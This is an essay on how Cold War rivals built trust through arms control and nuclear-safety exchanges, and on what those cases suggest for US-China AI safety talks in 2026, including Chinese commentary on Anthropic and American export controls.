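### Missiles and inspectors

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on medium-range missiles to SDI. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

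Reagan had first proposed eliminating most of these missiles in 1981. The United States had none of them in Europe at the time, and many people thought he had chosen terms Moscow was sure to reject. Gorbachev was therefore accepting an American proposal and did not have to ask Americans to trust a Soviet one.

He also accepted the kind of inspections that Soviet leaders had refused since the Baruch Plan. Americans could visit Soviet missile bases at short notice and watch crews destroy the missiles. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. After that, some Americans became less keen on inspections. In talks on a treaty to halve strategic weapons, the US Navy refused on-site checks of its submarine-launched cruise missiles, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

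The INF Treaty met one of Matlock's tests and helped meet another. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988. That month a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an "evil empire," as he had called it in 1983. Reagan said no and explained that he had been talking about another time and another era.

### Half a million men

On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. Its forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft (*Mikhail Gorbachev’s Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*). It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. In all, it would withdraw 50,000 troops and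 5,000 of the tanks from those three countries, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units.

These cuts were more persuasive than their overall size suggests. They would remove only about a tenth of the Soviet troops in Eastern Europe but over 40 percent of the tank divisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. NATO had worried for decades about a sudden invasion by those divisions. Bunn and Holloway note that Gorbachev offered to withdraw more than NATO had asked for in any proposal in 14 years of talks.

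Khrushchev's troop cuts, which Dulles had put down to economic weakness, were much larger than Gorbachev's. They removed more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, but Washington did not respond cooperatively. Khrushchev was also boasting about his missiles at the time. The Soviet economy was in worse trouble under Gorbachev, but he cut the forces the West feared most and had already let inspectors in.

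### When the sceptics came round

American intelligence agencies didn't expect the cuts. Two weeks before the speech, they told the government that the Soviets preferred to negotiate mutual reductions and might try to pass off a reorganization as a unilateral cut. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke, and he said that if a week earlier his office had predicted a cut of 500,000, "we would have been told we were crazy."

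After Gorbachev's announcement, sceptics asked for details. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the conservative Heritage Foundation asked whether he would disband combat units or construction brigades, and pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. The question was fair because no one had yet seen any tanks withdrawn.

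Military officers were among the first to be impressed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if the Soviets made the cuts, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would practically disappear. He could say so without trusting Gorbachev, because even a hostile Soviet leader would have had trouble launching an invasion once those tanks were gone.

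The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, and his advisers were harder to convince. When Bush met Gorbachev after the speech, he said he would need a little time to review the issues. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that he had opposed an early summit because Gorbachev could use the goodwill from it to weaken Western resolve. In an intelligence estimate the following spring, some analysts argued that Gorbachev was seeking breathing space and that Moscow might turn hostile again once its economy recovered. Others believed he had fundamentally rethought Soviet interests.

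In June 1989 the Solidarity movement won Poland's elections, and Moscow let it take power. After visiting Poland and Hungary in July, Bush wrote to Gorbachev proposing that they meet without waiting for an agreement. They met in Malta that December, a month after the Berlin Wall opened. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, dated the end of the Cold War to August 1990, when he joined the Soviet foreign minister in Moscow to condemn Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

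Letting Eastern Europe's governments fall might have changed minds when the troop cuts had not, because a leader who wanted only breathing space would have been much less likely to do it. Suppose an American official in 1987 thinks it 80 percent likely that Gorbachev is such a leader. He thinks 20 percent of such leaders would admit inspectors, compared with 60 percent of leaders who had really changed course, so the INF Treaty lowers his suspicion to 57 percent. A leader with a failing economy might cut his army in either case, so the official puts those figures at 60 and 80 percent, and the speech announcing the cuts lowers his suspicion only to 50 percent. But if he thinks just 5 percent of the breathing-space leaders would let their allies' governments fall, compared with 50 percent of the others, his suspicion drops to 9 percent when Gorbachev does it.

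Gorbachev probably didn't intend this as a signal. He had promised Eastern Europe freedom of choice, but he expected reform, not the collapse of nearly every communist government there within a year. So some of the strongest evidence of his good intentions came from how he responded when his plans went wrong.

By September 1991 Bush was making unilateral offers himself. He announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and surface ships, and would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Gorbachev answered eight days later with cuts that went further. Bush required no inspections, but that doesn't prove he fully trusted Moscow, because he was also worried about who would end up controlling Soviet weapons as the country fell apart.

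### Why some offers worked better

| Offer | What the sender gave up | How the rival could check | What the sender wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | Little at first | From a distance | The same restraint | Treaty within seven weeks |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | More than 18 months of tests | Seismographs, later an offer of inspectors | The same restraint | Washington kept testing |
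| Shared missile defense, 1986 | Nothing yet | Impossible until the system existed | Freedom to test defenses | Gorbachev didn't believe it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 1,846 Soviet missiles for 846 American ones | Inspectors on site | American missiles of the same kind | Both sides carried it out |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | By watching the units leave | A response, but nothing specific | Gradual acceptance |

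A large sacrifice wasn't always necessary or sufficient. Kennedy gave up less than Gorbachev did with his moratorium, but Khrushchev wanted a test ban and Reagan didn't. Verification mattered more consistently. The receiver could check the offers that succeeded, but not a promise to share a machine that hadn't been built.

Repeating his offers helped Gorbachev because he kept adding new concessions, first on inspections, then on missiles, then on tanks. In Andrew Kydd's terms, he kept taking risks that an untrustworthy leader would have avoided.

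Leaders could defend an offer more easily at home if it was conditional on reciprocity, because they could answer critics who accused them of giving things away. Bunn and Holloway find that all but one of the unilateral steps that rivals reciprocated between 1957 and 1972 were conditional on matching action. Gorbachev set no such condition on his cuts in 1988, and Soviet generals complained that NATO had given too little in return. Bunn and Holloway suggest that prior talks or a condition might have protected him, but also think his cuts produced more important long-term results than any of the conditional measures.

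The receiver's domestic politics also mattered. Reagan's reputation as an anticommunist helped him win Senate approval of the INF Treaty, 93 to 5. But Bush needed conservative support in the 1988 election and wasn't eager to advance arms control. Western governments also had some use for a Soviet threat. While Gorbachev was in New York, the Italian defense minister complained to an American envoy that it was hard to maintain support for defense spending because parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat." MacEachin joked to the senators that there were not many homes for "old wizards of Armageddon."

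Sometimes one part of a government accepts an offer that another part has rejected. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, and Gorbachev later maintained a moratorium on testing them. The Reagan administration tested one anyway in 1985. The next year Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviets continued to refrain from testing.

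### What a few successes can show

Historians study these offers partly because they worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often such offers work. Bunn and Holloway's longer list includes failures, such as Khrushchev's troop cuts and Jimmy Carter's attempt to get something in return for canceling the neutron bomb. They also believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional steps after the Cuban crisis. Leaders may therefore have made such offers mainly when they already expected the other side to accept, in which case the conditions may deserve less credit for the success.

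The cases show that deep distrust can give way without a change of government on the distrustful side. They also show that a sincere government may keep secrets. In November 1988 Gorbachev warned the Politburo not to publish the true size of Soviet military spending yet, because other countries would stop believing in his new foreign policy. An American who discovered that he was hiding the figures could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the policy was insincere.

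A rival explanation is that Soviet economic decline ended the Cold War and that signaling hardly mattered. MacEachin had predicted before the speech that Gorbachev would have to shift resources from the military. The German analyst Christoph Bertram (1988), in *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength*, thought that the economy required rapid cuts, but that announcing them also showed Gorbachev's authority at home. Bush later credited American strength. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, replies that Gorbachev and his advisers denied being intimidated by it, and Zubok, in *Gorbachev’s Nuclear Learning*, emphasizes their fear of nuclear disaster. Bush and the former Soviet leaders had reasons to prefer their own versions, since Bush was seeking reelection in 1992 and the Soviet leaders probably did not want to say that the Americans had beaten them.

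Soviet economic decline explains well why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but it doesn't explain as well why Americans believed him, because Eisenhower's officials had used economic weakness as a reason to dismiss Khrushchev's cuts. Inspectors and the loss of Eastern Europe were much harder to dismiss. But a poorer Soviet Union was also less frightening whatever its leaders intended, so some Americans may have relaxed because of its weakness and only later decided that they had trusted Gorbachev.

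The military cuts and the loss of Eastern Europe that helped convince the Americans of Gorbachev's sincerity also angered Soviet officials, some of whom supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991. By the end of that year, the Soviet Union no longer existed. Soon after taking power, Xi Jinping told party officials to learn from the Soviet collapse. A Chinese leader who thinks of Gorbachev as the man who lost his country is unlikely to imitate him, even though his methods worked on the Americans.

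## What happened when nuclear rivals offered each other safety technology?

Pakistan suspected that American safety equipment would let Washington disable its bombs, and American politicians came to see a safety program with China as a security leak. Yet safety equipment ought to be easier to accept than the Baruch Plan or Open Skies. Those proposals would have required the Soviet Union to give up secrets or weapons, while a country that receives safety equipment keeps its weapons and gets help looking after them.

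### A lock for a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters the right code. It can stop a thief, a terrorist or an officer acting without orders. American officials first wanted PALs because they didn't fully trust the allies who had American nuclear weapons on their soil. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

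The details are secret, but the computer scientist Steven Bellovin worked out a good deal from unclassified sources. His *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) explains that half of American PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Newer ones contain a microprocessor, take a code of 6 or 12 digits, and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. They probably work by blocking the high-voltage electricity that fires the detonators. The lock has to interrupt something the weapon needs, or a thief could wire around it.

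Code locks work only if people use them properly. By the mid-1970s, American strategic missiles based in the United States also had code controls, but the launch code was eight zeros.

### Why help an enemy lock up its bombs?

A Soviet missile fired by a rogue officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on Khrushchev's orders, and the United States might well have retaliated. Washington therefore had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons. It also risked little by encouraging the Soviets to install them, since a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

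But a lock can change how its owner deploys the bomb. American generals opposed PALs at first, because they resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would fail in a war. Bellovin says they accepted the locks once they saw they could put locked weapons near the front line without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them. American officials later feared a similar effect in Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), they thought Pakistan might keep its weapons closer to ready for use if it had better control over them.

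Suppose a country keeps 20 weapons ready to fire, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of unauthorized use in a year. The total risk is about 2 percent a year. Locks that prevent 80 percent of unauthorized uses would cut it to 0.4 percent. If the country then feels safe enough to keep 100 weapons ready, the risk returns to about 2 percent, and its rivals also face 80 more weapons that it could fire on purpose.

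### What a foreign lock might reveal or hide

An engineer who fits a PAL needs to know how the weapon's firing system works, so a country that lets a rival's engineer fit one reveals that system to the rival. It may also give the rival a way to disable the bomb. PALs respond to several codes, for example to arm the weapon, disarm it or change the code. The receiver would have trouble proving that there wasn't another code known only to the manufacturer.

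After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that Pakistani officials suspected American-made parts might contain a secret "kill switch." Their suspicion was reasonable, because PALs can disable weapons and a hidden switch would have been very useful to a government afraid of extremists seizing Pakistan's arsenal.

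The Americans could have dispelled the suspicion by letting Pakistani engineers take the lock apart, but some officials already feared that PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Coe and Vaynman found much the same problem in arms inspections, where anything that reassured one side would expose the other.

### Sharing an idea and sharing a skill

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why Washington helped Moscow with nuclear safety but refused PALs to China and Pakistan. He argues that the answer depends partly on the kind of knowledge the receiver needs. Competent engineers can build a simple safety device once they hear about the idea. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Experts have to pass that knowledge on in person, and they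 need to know each other well enough to help without giving away secrets.

The early PALs were simple enough for another country to copy from a description. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. Ding finds that the Soviets had adopted locks by the end of the 1960s. According to Bellovin, however, the United States offered the technology in 1971 and Moscow declined because it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people." The army, the KGB and a political officer shared control of Soviet weapons. Both accounts could be true if the Soviets had locks on some weapons and didn't want American help with the rest, but there is some doubt about how much McNaughton's speech achieved. Moscow could copy the idea without putting American equipment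 in its bombs, so it didn't have to fear an American kill switch.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, poorly paid staff were guarding enormous amounts of nuclear material, and Russia needed much more than an idea to secure it. In the 1990s, American laboratories sent scientists to work alongside the staff. The Stimson Center says that the wider American aid program eliminated more than 7,000 warheads and engaged over 100,000 former Soviet scientists in peaceful research with the West. This is Ding's best example of countries sharing tacit knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about rivals because Russia was desperate for money and no longer regarded the United States as an enemy.

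The Bush administration spent almost $100 million on a classified program to help Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. The help included advice on best practices but not permissive action links (PALs). The Columbia Journalism Review (2007) criticized the New York Times for knowing about the program for three years before reporting it. The secrecy probably suited Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who didn't have to explain to his public why Americans were involved with the country's bombs.

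Atomic scientists in Washington generally wanted to share PALs, but State Department officials replied that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and American law forbade it. The treaty bars its members from helping countries it doesn't recognize as nuclear powers, such as Pakistan, to make nuclear weapons. It does recognize China, so the legal objection to sharing PALs with China should have been weaker.

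### China asks for help

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and they asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that the Department of Energy refused, citing the treaty, and that Agnew thought this very shortsighted. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration also refused, fearing that it would reveal too much about American weapons.

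(Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he knows the story well but also has a reputation to defend in it.)

RAND blames the failure to share safety technology with China on a lack of earlier contact between experts, which fits Ding's theory, but the contact was closer than that suggests. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with ties to the Chinese weapons program, had been building a relationship with Los Alamos since 1978. In 1990 he arranged for five Americans to tour Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Chinese officials knew that three of the five worked in intelligence analysis, and evidently considered the contact valuable enough to tolerate some spying.

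In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that Chinese warheads seemed vulnerable to accidents. If the explosives in one went off at a single point, for instance because someone dropped it, they might set off a nuclear explosion. The State Department approved an exchange program that July, but limited it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material, which left out warhead safety. Officials worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea, and six agencies supervised the scientists' work.

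Joint projects began in 1997. The most important took place in Beijing in June 1998, when scientists from both countries spent a week showing Chinese officials how to guard and keep count of nuclear material.

So the scientists got on well, but their governments decided how much that would matter. Ding could fairly reply that visits and dinners can't replace the years of joint work that American and Russian scientists had. But the Chinese and American scientists lacked that experience largely because the US government wouldn't allow it.

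### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The concern had some basis, and the companies later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million. In October 1998 the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles.

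The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. On March 6, 1999, the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. The Times later admitted that it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

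A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that Chinese spies had acquired classified information about American warheads, which had probably sped up China's weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to consider how contacts between the laboratories might improve safety before ending those contacts. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report.

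The joint projects can't have been the source of the informant's material, because he came forward two years before they started. Earlier visits could have been the source, but Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

The exchanges ended anyway. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact with the Chinese, and Beijing cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. Republicans in Congress wanted to show that President Clinton's friendliness toward China had let it obtain American secrets. They didn't need evidence that lessons in guarding plutonium had leaked secrets, because the program involved the same laboratories and country as the spy story.

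### Two conditions for starting again

In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's main weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he would like to resume the exchanges. His superior, General Qian Shaojun, would agree only if a senior American official stated in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, favored resuming the exchanges. He could get the Bush administration to agree that they had been legal, but the Cox Report had convinced too many people that they couldn't have been beneficial. After several attempts, he said that the Chinese would just have to get over it. The Obama administration didn't provide the letter either, and the exchanges between weapons laboratories never resumed.

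The letter would have revealed no secrets and cost almost nothing to print, but signing it was politically difficult for Americans because it meant contradicting the Cox Report, a famous report about Chinese theft. Qian and Hu also had to consider opinion at home, where the media had repeated the report's accusations and many people had concluded that their celebrated bomb builders had merely copied the Americans. Hu said that the report had damaged him and Qian personally, and other Chinese weapons scientists were hurt that even family and friends seemed to believe it. Americans had written the report for a dispute with their own president, but it humiliated Chinese officials whose consent they later needed.

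Cooperation did continue with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China and the United States improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training center outside the city. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that has helped bring experts from both countries together, says rivalry has since derailed the official contacts (NTI, 2026). Hecker is unsure how much of the civilian improvement reached the weapons sites, because the Americans lost direct contact with those sites. Chinese weapons scientists meanwhile kept working with Russian ones, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than on security.

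### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Writers on AI often cite these cases. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Ding helped write, uses American and Soviet work on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on technology central to their rivalry. RAND agrees that experts should start talking early, but warns that AI safety methods often make AI more capable.

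That warning is well founded. A lock doesn't change the force of a bomb, but an AI model that reliably does what its owner wants is a better product, and probably a better weapon. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common safety technique, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. RAND notes that the same technique could train in Communist Party ideology just as well as American values. Tests of a model's hacking ability could help a developer improve that ability. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

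Ding's distinction between ideas and skills is only partly helpful for AI. A warning that some way of training makes models deceptive is easy to share, and a rival can learn from it what to look for, much as with McNaughton's speech. But while no one could build a better bomb from a description of a lock, a good AI laboratory can sometimes reproduce a valuable technique from a few sentences, so the idea may be the part worth protecting.

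Safety and capability partly overlapped in the nuclear case too. In 1994 Chinese scientists told their American visitors that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they carried one out that same week. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history Hecker cites, says the test was meant to prove the principles of advanced warheads, which later let China put several on one missile. The same series of tests did produce a safer explosive in 1996.

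Hecker also thinks the Chinese were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organized research, and that they later rebuilt their own laboratory along American lines. He means this as a defense against the charge of theft, but it also suggests that a visitor could learn something of great military value without seeing anything secret. That is a fair reason for an American AI company to be careful about whom it shows around.

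The closest thing in AI to a PAL may be protection against theft. Better security around a model's weights would keep terrorists from stealing them without making the model more capable. But it would also keep American spies out of Chinese systems, so parts of the American government might not want to share it.

A Chinese company might worry that an American safety tool contains a kill switch, since software that can shut down a misbehaving model can also shut down a useful one. If the tool were ordinary code, the company's engineers could read every line, whereas Pakistan's engineers could not see inside a sealed lock. If the tool included a trained AI model, reading it would help much less, because even a model's developers can't reliably use its weights to predict everything it will do.

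Withholding a safety method may only delay a rival. By 1994, Hecker's team suspected that Russia had given China the help with PALs that Washington had refused. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques on their own, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. It therefore considers nontechnical subjects, such as how to report accidents, safer to discuss. These probably do carry less technical risk, but the laboratory exchanges covered only guarding and counting nuclear material, and the uproar over the Cox Report still ended them.

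## How have Beijing and Washington read each other's AI safety proposals?

The Cox Report persuaded many American politicians that nuclear scientists' exchanges with China had helped it steal secrets. Some Americans now expect China to use AI safety talks in the same way. Chinese officials and writers more often complain that Washington wants safety rules to keep China behind. Each side can point to real events to support its suspicions, though some of the harshest statements come from people who don't speak for either government.

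### What Yuyuan Tantian demanded

Yuyuan Tantian's August 2026 post *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease") mostly attacks the company's character. It begins with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has predicted that AI could cure most diseases and end poverty. It argues that people who believe they are saving humanity won't worry much about taking some user data without consent. Much of its evidence is complaints about the programming tool Claude Code. For example, a developer noticed in January that the tool was contacting a website every few seconds, and since August 14 it has decided by default which of its own actions need a user's approval.

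The writers then accuse Anthropic of wanting to control the world as it controls its users' computers. They cite an essay in which Amodei proposed that an alliance of democracies control the AI supply chain, keep chips from its rivals and use AI to gain a military advantage. They acknowledge that Anthropic quarreled with the Pentagon over who should decide how the military uses Claude, which might suggest that the company isn't an arm of the state. But they conclude that it then sought power by influencing the rules instead. It spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to a group that focuses on regulating AI risk.

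They therefore claim that the "control" Washington proposes would make China accept an order that American companies helped define. They set two conditions for serious talks.

The first condition is that the two countries agree on which dangers are real and which are only competition. The writers complain that Americans call Chinese models a security threat for being cheaper and more open. They argue that if an American company gets to define safety, it will always find its competitors unsafe. The second condition is that the United States prove its rules bind its own companies, by investigating them, publishing how they identify users and letting outsiders audit them. The writers doubt that Washington is willing. An early version of its 2026 order on AI security would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release, but the final version cut this to 30 days and made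 it voluntary.

The post's insults make it easy to miss its offer for the two countries to jointly test and restrict capabilities that could cause serious harm. The offer is close to what American officials say they want, except that Beijing would have an equal say in which capabilities to restrict.

The criticism of Claude Code is partly unfair, since one of the options it condemns has "dangerously" in its name and works only if a user turns it on. The complaint about American rules is stronger. When a government asks a rival to restrict its AI companies but lets its own refuse inspection, the rival has good reason to question that government's motives.

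### Who speaks for China?

CCTV created Yuyuan Tantian in 2019, during the trade war with the first Trump administration. A director at CCTV's parent group has called such accounts light cavalry for tough battles over public opinion. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* explains that *People's Daily*, the news agency Xinhua and CCTV News rank highest among Chinese media and usually represent the party and state directly. *Global Times* ranks lower, which lets it send deliberately ambiguous signals. Yuyuan Tantian is harder to place, because it belongs to a top-ranking broadcaster but publishes on social media. This probably suits Beijing, because American officials will take the conditions seriously, but Chinese officials can drop them without contradicting anything the government has said in its own name.

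On September 12 Amodei published an essay that called for slowing AI development worldwide, with China's cooperation, and for keeping restrictions on advanced chip sales to China. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Foreign Ministry was more restrained. Its spokesman said only that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that everyone should work together. Other ministries can be sharper when Washington makes a specific threat. After Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism," Xiao reports.

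Individual scholars have more room to propose terms. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out three of them during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, as AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* recounts:

- Reciprocity. The two countries should exchange incident reports and testing methods, but China would not let Washington fold it "passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.
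- Bounded scope. Cooperation should cover specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. It shouldn't become an excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security matters.
- Openness. A few technological powers shouldn't form a closed club, and developing countries should take part.

Cai's first two terms are close to Yuyuan Tantian's conditions, without the abuse. Others had used similar language in between. In June an expert quoted by People's Daily Online (2026) accused Americans of overstretching the concept of national security, and Thorbecke quotes Xi making the same objection in July. Within four months, a scholar, a party newspaper's website, the president and a state broadcaster's account all made much the same demand. It is therefore probably the government's position, although the newsletter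 stresses that views like Cai's are not government policy. The four may not all believe it, since officials may have told some of them what line to take.

### Why "guardrails" sounds hostile in Beijing

American officials use "guardrails" to mean limits that stop competition from turning into conflict. But in March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said that Washington's guardrails meant China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked," according to VOA. He was talking about US-China relations as a whole rather than AI. The day before, Xi had accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China," according to Radio Free Asia's *China FM says conflict unavoidable if US pursues 'wrong path' in relations* (2023). So Chinese officials had publicly rejected the term three years before Bessent proposed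 AI guardrails.

The June article on People's Daily Online applies the encirclement narrative to AI. Li Yan, who works at a government-linked think tank in Beijing, argues that some Americans exaggerate the Chinese AI threat to stir up anti-China feeling at home, justify containment and rally allies to "jointly encircle China." This argument applies diversionary conflict theory to the Americans, casting them as the side that needs a foreign enemy. Lu Chuanying, of Tongji University, adds that American lobby groups want to protect their companies' market share. The article mentions one group that hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's.

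But the same article supports the new AI dialogue. Another of its experts, Chen Qi of Tsinghua University, proposes starting with less sensitive subjects to build trust. At least in the party press, claims of encirclement can appear alongside support for talks.

Chinese military writers apparently distrust arms control of any kind. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They also think, he says, that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. He doesn't name the strategists, and he mentions them to show that China won't negotiate in good faith. But their view is understandable, since the Baruch Plan might well have preserved an American advantage, and Gorbachev's concessions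 did come shortly before his country fell apart. An officer who believed that history was repeating itself would oppose a limit on AI out of fear, even if he had no plan to exploit anyone.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, describes a related belief among some Chinese observers that Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. By this logic, an American offer to negotiate about AI is a sign that China is catching up and should keep going.

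### What feeds Chinese suspicion

American restrictions on China have grown along with American interest in safety talks. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power. Export controls are the oldest of several grievances that Chinese critics can now raise.

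Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, citing national security, according to Bloomberg. It also refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, Semafor reported. Both decisions are easy to defend if the danger is that a hostile state might use the models for attacks. But Anthropic also sells to competitors of Chinese companies, so Yuyuan Tantian could plausibly call treating users differently by region a commercial tactic presented as a safety measure.

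The same government tests of AI models can serve safety or competition. Geopolitechs reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. That result measures who is ahead, and a Chinese official who sees American testers making such comparisons may not want to give them better access. Some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations could be used to collect intelligence. They would probably refuse to let outsiders examine a model's weights or training data, but without such access it would be hard to check whether China was keeping a promise.

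Some Americans have confirmed this fear while trying to win support for the talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to persuade Americans who think the talks are a gift to China, but to a Chinese reader it sounds like a plan to use the talks for spying.

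Anthropic has also made it hard to separate its warnings about AI from its warnings about China. In a paper imagining the state of AI in 2028, it wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. When the company called for a possible pause in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that it had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticizes the company for too often merging two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive advantage. A Chinese leader could accept the first claim but not the second, so presenting them together encourages him to reject both.

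Even an American government that cared only about safety would have some reason to slow China down. If Washington made its own companies wait for safety reviews before releasing powerful models, Chinese companies would catch up, so Washington would want them to wait as well. Geopolitechs describes this as one of the likely American motives. Beijing could correctly read a proposal for such reviews as an attempt to slow Chinese companies and still be wrong to conclude that Washington didn't care about safety.

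Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises will last. They worry that a later Congress or president could abandon an agreement, then use China's disclosures as evidence that it was hiding something. That worry gives Beijing a reason to refuse an offer even if the president making it is sincere.

### McGuire's case for pressure

Chris McGuire thinks China uses safety talks to get technology. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He wrote this before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments were considering a new dialogue.

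McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind. His main evidence is the 2024 dialogue. He says Washington sent leading technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also cites chip smuggling, distillation and China's long refusal to accept serious arms control. He believes China would be unlikely to keep an agreement limiting its AI, and that nobody could verify whether it had.

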